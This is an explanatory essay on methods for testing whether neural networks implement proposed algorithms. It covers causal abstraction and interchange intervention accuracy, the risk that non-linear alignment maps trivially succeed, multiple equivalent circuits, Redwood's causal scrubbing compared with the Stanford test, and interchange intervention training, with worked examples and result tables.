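They began with hierarchical equality and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With the linear map, IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as in the Stanford experiments. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the drop that had suggested where the network computes the equalities disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most complex maps still reached more than 80% IIA, compared with about 50% for guessing.

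No kind of map worked for one algorithm, whose only variable is the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed at about 50%. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists (or nearly so, since this task's inputs are continuous), but training didn't find it. The map's IIA on its own training examples was at most 55% with 1,280,000 examples but more than 99% with 1,000. This is consistent with the map acting as a lookup table, because a table of limited size can store a thousand answers but not a million.

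A more revealing experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The networks had to judge whether objects 3 and 4 match and at least one of two other pairs also matches. An algorithm can check the conditions in that order ("And-Or"), or it can combine the match between objects 3 and 4 with each of the other pairs and accept either combination ("And-Or-And"). Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm and to keep the algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of the second layer, then tested both algorithms on both networks at that layer.

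| Network trained to use | Linear map, And-Or-And | Linear map, And-Or | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | nearly perfect |
| And-Or | about 0.65 | about 1.00 | perfect |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map could not distinguish between them. This is strong evidence against unrestricted maps but weaker evidence for linear ones, because training had placed the variables in neurons, where a linear map is bound to find them. A variable stored non-linearly, such as in one digit of a number like 3.72, would have been a harder test.

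The team then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the name-completion task. For example, the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should be completed with "Juana". The algorithm has one true-or-false variable, which records whether the giver is the first of the two names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The trained versions of the two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, aligned less well than the untrained ones, perhaps because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions.

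The 410-million-parameter model started to master the task around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect IIA only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The linear maps' IIA roughly tracked the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they measure something about the model itself, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear maps' IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

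### Held-out inputs and ordinary accuracy

Two checks make the results for untrained models less alarming. One is to run the network without a swap. The map and its inverse then cancel, so an untrained model gives its own wrong answers. The formal definition of causal abstraction includes this case, so these alignments satisfy the IIA measure but not the definition. Sutter and colleagues accept this, which is why they assume that the network solves the task. But if a network does solve the task, this check can't detect that someone has matched it with the wrong algorithm, as in the table above.

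The other check is to test on inputs that differ more from the training inputs. In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared no sentences, but they did share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps found no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map's IIA was still perfect and the linear map's was reasonably high. A researcher who had held out only sentences would have concluded that an untrained model follows the algorithm. The choice of what to hold out therefore matters as much as the score, which is why the Alpaca study's tests with new price brackets and new answer words were useful.

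### Probes, rocks and walls

Researchers had already debated a similar problem with probes, since a complex probe may itself compute the information it seems to find. Some responded with controls such as Hewitt and Liang's random labels. Others measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, or how briefly one could describe the probe and its errors. Tiago Pimentel, the senior author of the 2025 paper, had worked on these questions. He and his co-authors consider the probing dispute unresolved and expect alignment maps to raise the same problem. Interventions, unlike probes, test what a network uses, but a sufficiently complex map can itself supply what the network appears to use.

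Philosophers have debated an older version of this problem. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. A rock passes through a series of distinct physical states, and we can label them so that the series matches the steps of any given computation. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern of its molecules had the right structure. If they were right, the claim that a system carries out a particular computation would be trivial.

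David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that such labels describe only what happened. He argued that a system implements a computation only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it was never in. He added that each variable in a computation needs its own part of the system, and that these parts must affect each other in the right way.

Interchange interventions meet Chalmers's demand about what would have happened in other circumstances, which is one reason causal abstraction looked like a good account of implementation. But the map in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues also passes all of these tests, so any objection to it has to rest on Chalmers's other demand, that variables correspond to separate parts of the system. In the theorem's construction, each coordinate depends on the whole layer and identifies the whole input, so it is hard to see it as a separate part.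 But the rotations that DAS learns also mix neurons. The Stanford group gave up the requirement that variables occupy separate neurons when it adopted DAS, so it needs another reason to accept rotations and reject lookup tables.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Icard defend an account of implementation based on causal abstraction, and argue that the role of representation is best studied in connection with generalization and prediction. On this view, the trouble with the lookup table is that it predicts nothing, because it has entries only for combinations whose answers someone has already worked out. If a rotation learned from some prices still works for others, we do learn something new about the network.

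I think this reply answers the theorem, but it doesn't fully answer the experiments. The non-linear maps did generalize to new sentences and new pairs of objects, even in untrained networks. Generalization comes in degrees, so researchers have to say which new inputs an alignment must handle. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. Researchers with reason to think a feature is linear can use linear maps. The rest have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed way to do so.

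### More than one algorithm

Even if an alignment uses only linear maps and works on new inputs, it does not show that the network carries out the proposed algorithm rather than another one, because several algorithms may pass the same tests.

A simple network could receive two bits, *a* and *b*, store both in its middle layer, and compare them in its last step to answer whether they differ. One hypothesis is that the middle layer holds *a*, which the last step compares with *b*. Copying the coordinate for *a* from source to base gives the output this hypothesis predicts for every pair of inputs. A rival hypothesis is that the middle layer already holds the answer and the last step only copies it out. This hypothesis also passes every swap, because replacing the whole middle layer always gives the source's answer. Yet the two hypotheses differ on whether the network has compared the bits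 by the middle layer.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux, Silviu Maniu, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard studied how often several explanations fit the same network. They used small networks and simple Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several algorithms aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm aligned with different subspaces. Methods that start from the network instead of an algorithm had the same problem. These methods look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour, and then interpret it. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations.

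They left open whether this is a defect. If an explanation only has to predict what a network will do and how to change it, several may be good enough. Some cases are harmless because one algorithm is a coarser version of another, as with Alpaca's one-variable and two-variable algorithms. The example with two bits is more troubling, but we can settle it with a finer test that looks inside the rival's subspace for a part that holds *a* alone. Geiger and colleagues did this with BERT and found that a supposed entailment relation was really the identities of two words.

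The same problem appears in real language models, at least for circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D", later sees "A B C", and must continue with "D". They used tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and a mixed sample. The circuits looked different across bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. But connections that seemed specific to one band also helped with the others, and in all models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that internal representations from one band could replace those from another.

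Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the search method picks one of many equivalent circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. Their conclusion covers only connections between whole components, so bands might still differ in token positions or in features inside a component. Having many equivalent circuits casts more doubt on claims about which components perform a computation than on claims about what they compute.

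### Comparing the candidates

Two other papers from 2026 don't assume that there is a unique explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. In their view, a network that implements a proposed algorithm must align with it, but alignment alone doesn't show that the network implements it. Their method makes variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, for instance by altering components that don't affect the behaviour. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 1 if its own variants are closer half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

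Sun and Toneva first tried their method on small transformers, built by hand to judge whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The transformers used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting and counting algorithms scored 0.01. On the name-completion task, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. For the language models, however, Sun and Toneva needed to know which components lie outside the circuit. They also measured similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, so the measurement still assumes linearity.

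*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with a list of candidate abstractions and chooses interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree. Each result eliminates some of them. The procedure stops when no allowed intervention within a chosen resource limit can distinguish the remaining candidates. Several may be left, but they all make the same predictions for those interventions.

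The researchers tested the procedure on images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from labels based on shape 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a network was responding to.

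The guarantee holds only if the true abstraction is among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, certificates for interventions on that unit could be wrong without warning. Twenty more randomly chosen interventions refuted 69% of these certificates.

### The controls researchers now use

Some researchers now design their DAS experiments with these objections in mind. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how language models distinguish what is true in reality from what is true in a painting, a belief or the past. A typical prompt gives a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mentions the cup again. They used DAS to find a subspace of at most four dimensions that controls which colour the model outputs.

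They cite the triviality theorem and list their safeguards against it. They allowed only linear subspaces, and counted only how far the learned subspace's effect exceeded that of random subspaces and of a simple swap that involves no claim about mechanism. They also trained the subspace on one kind of context and tested it on the others. It controlled those too, with a transfer index between 0.71 and 0.89 across three model families, well above the random baseline. In a related test, which pushed activations along a direction instead of swapping them, they used 20 random directions as the baseline because a single one had proved unreliable.

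Transfer is the most persuasive of these results because nothing in the training rewarded it. One reason for some caution is that the intervention in one of the three models was at layer 34 of 36, where a subspace that selects between two candidate words could easily look like one that selects between reality and a painting. The interventions in the other two models were near the middle, so this can't explain the whole pattern.

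Safeguards against triviality don't necessarily protect against the illusion. For example, the diagonal in the three-neuron network is linear, outperforms almost any random direction and works for every input. To rule out the illusion, a researcher has to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect anything downstream, or swap a larger subspace that contains the direction, and check whether the effect remains.

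## Causal scrubbing and the Stanford test compared

In December 2022, two years after the Stanford group's first experiments with BERT, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a test much like the interchange intervention. Researchers at Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, objected that people checked their claims about a network's mechanism with ad hoc experiments and their own judgment. They wanted a method closer to automated software testing, in which a researcher would write down a precise hypothesis and a program would derive the tests from it. They hoped that such tests would help people check explanations of powerful AI systems before deployment, and that algorithms might one day search for explanations that no person needs to understand.

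### What the two groups knew of each other

Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and others had studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, and their study inspired the Redwood team. The related-work sections of the team's post and of a longer write-up, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, mention no Stanford paper. Readers noticed the resemblance to Stanford's work and pointed to an overview of it, Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. A member of the Redwood team replied that they had known that work well, considered it different in important ways and had forgotten to cite it.

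The closest technical link between the groups is path patching, which intervenes on the connection between two components rather than on a whole component. Suppose a network computes *h* from its input, then *r* = 2*h*, and outputs *h* + *r*. If *h* is 1 on the base input and 5 on the source input, the base output is 3. An interchange intervention on *h* sets it to 5, which changes *r* to 10 and the output to 15. To patch only the path from *h* to *r*, a researcher first runs the base with *h* set to 5 and records that *r* is 10, then runs the base again with *r* fixed at 10 and *h* left at 1, which gives 11. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because one intervention supplies the value for the next.

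Some researchers worked with both groups. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who co-wrote causal scrubbing, was the first author of a 2023 paper on path patching, with Aryaman Arora as a co-author. Arora later joined the Stanford group and helped write pyvene and the general theory.

### How scrubbing works

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the proposed interpretation, and a correspondence that pairs each step of the interpretation with a part of the network. Researchers may redraw the network's graph, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new graph gives the same outputs. They don't have to specify how the activations encode a value.

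In Redwood Research's example, the input contains three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D reports whether at least one check succeeded. The third number and a component C don't matter. With some made-up inputs, the algorithm works like this:

1. Pick a random reference input, say (5, 6, 7). Under the hypothesis, D is true.
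2. For D, pick a random input on which D is also true, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, say (4, 9, 1). For B, pick one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number is, say (1, 2, 9).
4. For C, pick any input at all. Do the same for the numbers that shouldn't matter to A and B.
5. Let the network compute its answer from this mixture, and score the answer against the label of the reference input. Repeat many times and average the scores.

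D now combines A's response to a 4 with B's response to a 2. The network has received none of the reference input's numbers, but its answer should still be correct if the hypothesis is right.

Redwood describes this mixing by unfolding the network into a tree, or "treeifying" it, so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Suppose an input feeds components P and Q, P also feeds Q, and the output depends on both. In the ordinary network, replacing P and Q fixes everything the output depends on, so the output can mix at most two inputs. The tree has two copies of P, one for the output and one for Q, so three different inputs can influence the output. Computing the tree can take a lot of time. In a chain of 32 nodes in which each reads from all the earlier ones, there are 2³⁰ (more than a billion) paths from the first to the last. The algorithm recurses only along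 the paths in the hypothesis, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with its value on a randomly chosen input. Researchers who want to show that a component is irrelevant have more often set its activations to zero or to their average. Redwood objects that this puts the network into states it may never otherwise reach. For example, a component might output +1 or −1 equally often, with no connection to the task, and a later layer might square that output and rely on getting 1. Setting the component to its average gives the later layer 0, which may ruin the answer. Resampling removes the information about the particular input but keeps the usual range of values, so the later layer still gets +1 or −1 and the square is still 1.

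### The parenthesis checker

Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one. Redwood's hypothesis concerned three attention heads, which are components that move information between token positions. Under the hypothesis, two of the heads indicate whether the counts are equal, and the third indicates whether the nesting is correct.

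Redwood measured the result as the share of loss recovered, where loss is a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. The intact network's loss of 0.0003 counts as 100%, and the loss of 4.30 from shuffling its answers among the strings counts as 0%.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads check that the counts are equal, one checks nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
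| The two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with details of how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As in the second row, with details of how the nesting head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The score drops as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, because more detailed claims allow more replacements. Testing the complete hypothesis mixes up to 51 inputs in one run. Redwood concluded that its account was subtly wrong or incomplete in several ways. The first two rows also show a weakness of the method, which is that an incorrect description can score well. The hypothesis in the first row names the wrong feature, but it scored 88% because equal counts and the right feature nearly always occur together.

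The 72% is less impressive than it looks. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, and a rule that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, less than half the scrubbed network's 1.22. The percentage hides this because it is measured against the loss from shuffling the network's answers, which is very high for such a confident network. A Redwood researcher later agreed that the team should probably have reported this comparison, but still considered the explanation meaningful, since the scrubbed network keeps the original's confidence and so incurs a large loss for each mistake. The 82% accuracy gives this view some support, because always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

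### Hypotheses that separate the two tests

Causal scrubbing intervenes only in the network, and only in ways that should leave every value in the hypothesis unchanged. The Stanford test intervenes in both the network and the high-level model, often in ways that should change the answer. Its score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is how often their outputs agree. Scrubbing also compares averages, so errors on different inputs can cancel out, whereas IIA counts every disagreement.

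Both tests compare only outputs, so a hypothesis can pass them even if it describes steps that the network doesn't perform. Suppose a network always answers "yes", and its one hidden neuron records whether a number is even. The hypothesis that the neuron records whether the number is greater than 5, and that the answer is "yes" either way, is false. But every swap leaves the network's answer and the hypothesis's answer at "yes", so IIA is 100%, and scrubbing recovers all the performance. Constructive abstraction, the formal relation behind the Stanford test, rules the hypothesis out because the neuron has the same activation for 3 and 7, so no map can translate it into "greater than 5".

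Even if such maps exist, perfect IIA doesn't guarantee full abstraction. Suppose two neurons, *y* and *z*, each read the number directly and record whether it is greater than 5, but the hypothesis is that *z* gets this information from *y*. The answer is still always "yes", so every swap gives the predicted output and IIA is perfect. But after a swap that changes *y*, the high-level *Z* changes and the neuron *z* does not, so full abstraction fails. This mismatch can't occur with a single intermediate variable and a map for it, because only the output lies downstream. The Stanford group's 2021 guarantee that perfect IIA implies abstraction applies to that case.

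Causal scrubbing can accept a false hypothesis that the Stanford test rejects. Suppose a network adds two numbers, storing the first in neuron *b* and the second in neuron *c*. A false hypothesis holds that each neuron contains both numbers and that the output is the sum of the pair in *b*. With base (2, 3) and source (10, 20), swapping *b* gives 10 + 3 = 13 in the network but 10 + 20 = 30 in the high-level model, so the Stanford test rejects the hypothesis. Scrubbing can replace *b* only with its value on an input that has the same pair of numbers, which is the same input, so it changes nothing and gives a perfect score. Any network would pass under a hypothesis of this kind, so a scrubbing score means little unless we know how many replacements the hypothesis allowed.

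Swapping one variable at a time, as the early Stanford papers did, can miss errors that scrubbing finds. Imagine five neurons that all record whether a number is between 5 and 10, and a network that goes by the majority. A false hypothesis gives them different jobs:

- Two neurons check that the number is at least 5.
- Two check that it is at most 10.
- One checks both conditions.
- The answer is "yes" if at least four of the five checks succeed.

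This gives the right answer for every number. Changing one neuron never changes the network's answer, because the other four outweigh it. Changing one variable never changes the high-level answer either. If the base number is in range, the other four checks still succeed, and if it is out of range, at least two still fail. IIA is therefore 100%.

Swapping the first two neurons together exposes the error. With base 1 and source 7, two of the network's five neurons output "yes", so the network outputs "no". In the high-level model, four of the five checks succeed, so the model outputs "yes". Later versions of the Stanford test allow joint swaps. Scrubbing replaces all the neurons at once. If the inputs are 1, 7 and 18 in equal proportions, this lowers the share of "yes" answers from 33% to 23%.

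### Checking one step at a time

The AI safety researcher Erik Jenner has worked on a third approach, locally consistent abstraction, which tests each step of the hypothesis separately. It needs an explicit map τ from activations to the values of the high-level variables, which researchers would usually train. For each variable *X*, the condition is

*f*_X(τ(*a*)) = τ(*g*_X(*a*))

where *a* stands for the activations that feed into the step, *g*_X is the network's calculation and *f*_X is the high-level model's rule. This applies the condition for constructive abstraction to a single step. The map for the output has to be the identity, since otherwise a map that sent every output to the same value would make the final step pass trivially.

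This method rejects the hypothesis about the even-number neuron, despite the constant answer, because no suitable map exists. But it can accept an explanation that leaves out part of the network. Suppose a network computes an answer in two identical circuits and outputs the average, while the hypothesis mentions only one circuit. On ordinary inputs the circuits always agree, so the mentioned one predicts the output perfectly and the method accepts the hypothesis. The Stanford test rejects it, because if we change that circuit's value from 4 to 10, the network outputs 7 and the high-level model outputs 10. Scrubbing also rejects it, because scrubbing replaces the unmentioned circuit's value with the value that circuit has on a random input.

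| False or incomplete hypothesis | IIA, single swaps | IIA, joint swaps | Scrubbing | Local consistency on ordinary runs | Full abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled neuron behind a constant answer | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Every neuron holds the whole input | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Different jobs for five identical neurons | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
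| Only one of two identical circuits | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The strictest test is not always the most useful. If two circuits always give the same result on real inputs, an explanation that includes only one of them still correctly predicts everything the network will do in use, though someone who wants to edit the network needs to know about both. Tests that follow an intervention to the output also let small errors grow. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the hypothesis describes the same calculation with slightly less precise numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the error on the local check is small. After enough steps the two simulations no longer resemble each other, and the hypothesis would score as completely wrong on both IIA and scrubbing.

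The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. One interchange intervention or one local check takes time proportional to the size of the model, while one scrubbed output can take exponential time. But in the Stanford test, a high-level model with 20 variables has more than a million combinations of variables to swap. Researchers can only sample these combinations, and it isn't clear how much a small sample misses. Local checks avoid this problem but require training a map for every variable.

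### Scrubbing in Stanford's terms

In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues treat scrubbing as a form of ablation. They describe it with a high-level model that has only three variables: the input, the output and a switch. If the switch is off, the network runs normally. If it is on, scrubbing replaces the values on every connection, and the output should still show the behaviour under study. The human-readable hypothesis is not part of this model and is used only to select the source inputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing never intervenes on the hypothesis, so it doesn't establish which intervention on the network corresponds to which intervention on the hypothesis. They interpret scrubbing as a test of whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour.

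The Redwood team would probably accept only part of this. In the parenthesis experiment, changing the description of what two heads check raised the score from 88% to 93%, with the same heads and connections. The score therefore depends on what the variables mean as well as which components matter. Geiger and colleagues can accommodate this, because the hypothesis in their framework affects which interventions the experimenter samples, though it is not part of the three-variable model itself. Redwood, for its part, claims only that scrubbing checks whether inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis are also equivalent for the network, and acknowledges that this can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

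The restated algorithm also differs from the original. Redwood uses one random input for all the irrelevant connections into a component, because otherwise the result would depend on how finely the researcher divided the network. Geiger and colleagues draw a separate input for each connection. They score a hypothesis by how often the output stays the same, while Redwood compares average losses. For the complete parenthesis hypothesis, the first measure gives about 82%, since the original network is almost always right, and the second gives 72%.

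### What became of the two methods

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. They reported that it could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong false ones were, but they also found limitations. Conmy and others developed ACDC, which searches for circuits automatically. One of them credits causal scrubbing as an inspiration.

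Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the method. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote Redwood's post, said in a later review that the post's main contribution was negative results, and that he was glad they had led the team to stop. One of these results was about induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. The simple account of how they work recovered only 35% of the performance, and the team had to add several more pathways to reach 86%. Shlegeris thought few people had adopted causal scrubbing because it was annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad. He also doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and recommended judging interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks. In a reply, another researcher agreed that low scores had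 discouraged people, but pointed to successful uses on small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

Shlegeris had earlier said he was confused about whether an explanation that scores, for example, 50% is mostly right or basically wrong. The Stanford group faced the same question in 2020, when BERT matched the group's algorithm on only part of the data. Redwood came to see low scores as evidence that faithful explanations of large networks were out of reach. The Stanford researchers reported partial matches as findings, then looked for better alignments.

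## Interchange intervention training

When a network only partly matches an algorithm, a researcher can look for a better alignment between the two, or keep the algorithm and alignment and change the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which changes the network by using the swaps that test for an algorithm as training examples. The high-level model then serves as a specification that the trained network may or may not meet.

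### Training on swapped activations

Before training, the researcher writes the high-level model and decides which neurons should hold each of its variables.

1. The network processes a base input with the neurons for one variable swapped in from a source input.
2. The high-level model undergoes the same swap, and its output becomes the correct label.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to make that label more probable.

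The quantity to reduce is

ℓ(θ) = Σ Loss(high-level model's output on *b* after taking *V* from *s*, network's output on *b* after taking Π(*V*) from *s*)

summed over pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. Here θ stands for the network's weights and Π(*V*) for the neurons aligned with the variable *V*. Distributed alignment search (DAS) later used the same loss, but it freezes the weights and learns the alignment, while IIT fixes the alignment and learns the weights. Researchers normally add the ordinary loss on inputs without a swap.

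During backpropagation, the gradient flows from the swapped neurons into the source run, which produced their values, and from the other neurons into the base run. A single training step therefore updates the weights below the swap using gradients from both runs.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if a high-level model has one intermediate variable and the loss is zero for every pair, the model is a causal abstraction of the network. For high-level models with more variables, they trained on each variable separately, so the guarantee doesn't extend to swapping several at once.

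### A two-variable example

A small network computes AND from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons are

*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.50*x*₂

and it answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 is positive. It is right on all four inputs. The high-level model is the one from the AND example that introduced DAS, with one variable for each input, and the alignment pairs the first variable with *h*₁ and the second with *h*₂. Each variable allows 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and 6 of the 32 swaps go wrong, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%.

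One of the failures has base (0, 1) and source (1, 0) and swaps the first variable. The high-level model combines 1 from the source with 1 from the base and returns "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and returns "false". A single training step on this pair raises the 0.45 weight to 0.5012 through the source run and the 0.50 weight to 0.5512 through the base run. It also slightly changes the output weights and the constant. The same swap now gives about 0.13, and all 32 swaps give the correct output.

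The alternatives to IIT would not have found this mistake:

- Ordinary training uses only the four inputs, which the network already classifies correctly. It could make the network more confident, but its loss never includes the swapped state, which no input produces.
- Data augmentation builds new inputs from parts of old ones. Putting the source's first input into the base gives (1, 1), which the network also gets right.
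- Multi-task training adds a classifier that must read *x*₁ from *h*₁, and lets its errors change the network's weights. This is like training a probe without freezing the network. But *h*₁ is at least 0.45 when *x*₁ is 1 and at most 0.05 when it is 0, so a classifier can already separate the two cases.

### Vision, navigation and inference

The 2022 paper tested IIT on three tasks whose test examples differ systematically from the training ones. The first, MNIST-PVR, shows four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer: 0 to 3 means the answer is the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The training images leave out certain digits in each position, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right. The high-level model reads all four digits and then uses the pointer to select the answer. The team aligned the model's four digit variables with the four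 quadrants of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network.

| Training method | Correct answers on test set (%) | IIA on test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.09 | 16.88 |

Most of the gain comes from also swapping values between positions, as the last row shows. All four variables hold a digit, so the team could, for example, put the activations for a top-left 2 into the top-right quadrant. This teaches the network that a digit means the same thing in every position, which the training images alone don't. Data augmentation, which pastes parts of images into other positions, teaches this too and does nearly as well. The aligned layer is so close to the input that swapping its quadrants probably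 resembles swapping pixels, and alignments with later layers didn't work.

The second task is ReaSCAN, in which a network reads a command and a grid world and produces the actions that take an agent to the right object. The high-level model extracts the object's size, color and shape, finds the object, and computes the horizontal and vertical distances to it. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were exactly right on four kinds of new example, averaged over three runs.

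| Training method | New color and shape pairing | New size and shape pairing | New direction | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.98 | 41.67 | 0.00 | 5.72 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
| IIT | 74.12 | 65.65 | 0.26 | 10.20 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 | 74.84 | 14.72 | 25.82 |

IIT helped most with sizes, and the combined method did best everywhere. But the networks still failed on most examples in the last two columns, where the combined method's IIA was 11.79% and 8.49%.

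The third task was MQNLI, on which BERT had partly matched the natural logic algorithm in 2021. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to store one of the algorithm's variables, the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, in the vector above the first sentence's verb. When the variable was stored in layer 6 or later, both accuracy and IIA were close to 100%. Data augmentation gave perfect accuracy but very low IIA.

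This result illustrates the difference between solving a task and solving it with a particular algorithm, but the comparison favors IIT because the team tested every network at the location where it had trained the IIT networks to store the variable. The augmented BERT could have stored the same variable elsewhere or in a subspace, and this test would have missed it.

The team also found that the choice of alignment and the way they paired examples substantially affected performance. For MQNLI, they drew 20 sources for each of 50,000 base examples and tried to ensure that about half would have an effect.

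### Distilling language models

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) adds a loss that also trains the student to imitate the teacher when some activations in both networks are replaced with activations from another input. In one of its examples, both networks complete "I ate some ___" with some activations taken from "The water ___ solid". If the teacher then predicts "pizza" and the student "salad", training pushes the student toward the teacher's answer. The student is the high-level model here, so training changes the more abstract model.

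The teacher was a 12-layer BERT, and the students had 3 or 6 layers. Wu and colleagues trained the students on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and averaged the scores over 15 runs. A model's perplexity is lower when it gives the correct words higher probability.

| 6-layer student | Perplexity | GLUE (language understanding) | SQuAD (exact answers to questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 15.69 | 75.80 | 70.23 |
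| With swaps across all layers | 13.59 | 76.67 | 71.96 |
| As above, also matching activations under swaps | 13.45 | 77.14 | 71.94 |

The gains are consistent but modest. Wu and colleagues note that their student model reaches 97% of the GLUE score of a standard distilled model trained on 33 times as much text. Ordinary distillation on the same small corpus already reaches about 95%, so the swaps add only about two percentage points.

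Causal distillation also shows that a causal abstraction does not always help people understand a network. The student may be a good abstraction of the teacher, but nobody can interpret either network, so a match between them does not explain how either one works.

### Teaching a model the letters in its tokens

Most language models take tokens as input rather than individual letters, which makes it hard for them to reverse a string or unscramble a word. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses IIT to train T5-small, a Google language model, to represent each letter of a token separately. It assigns 16 of the 512 numbers in the token's first-layer vector to each letter and leaves 256 for other information.

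In one example, T5 is trained to reverse strings, and the algorithm for this task has one variable per letter. The base is "abc" and the source is "def". If the base's third letter takes the value of the source's first letter, the output should change from "cba" to "dba", and training pushes T5 to produce "dba". Because letters can move between positions, the network has to represent "d" the same way wherever it occurs.

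The table compares exact-match accuracy with that of ByT5, a model that reads text byte by byte.

| Task | T5 | T5 with IIT | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing strings, familiar tokens | 49.29 | 59.72 | 99.22 |
| Reversing strings, unseen tokens | 0.25 | 28.01 | 99.09 |
| Unscrambling words, unseen tokens | 2.91 | 72.63 | 74.71 |
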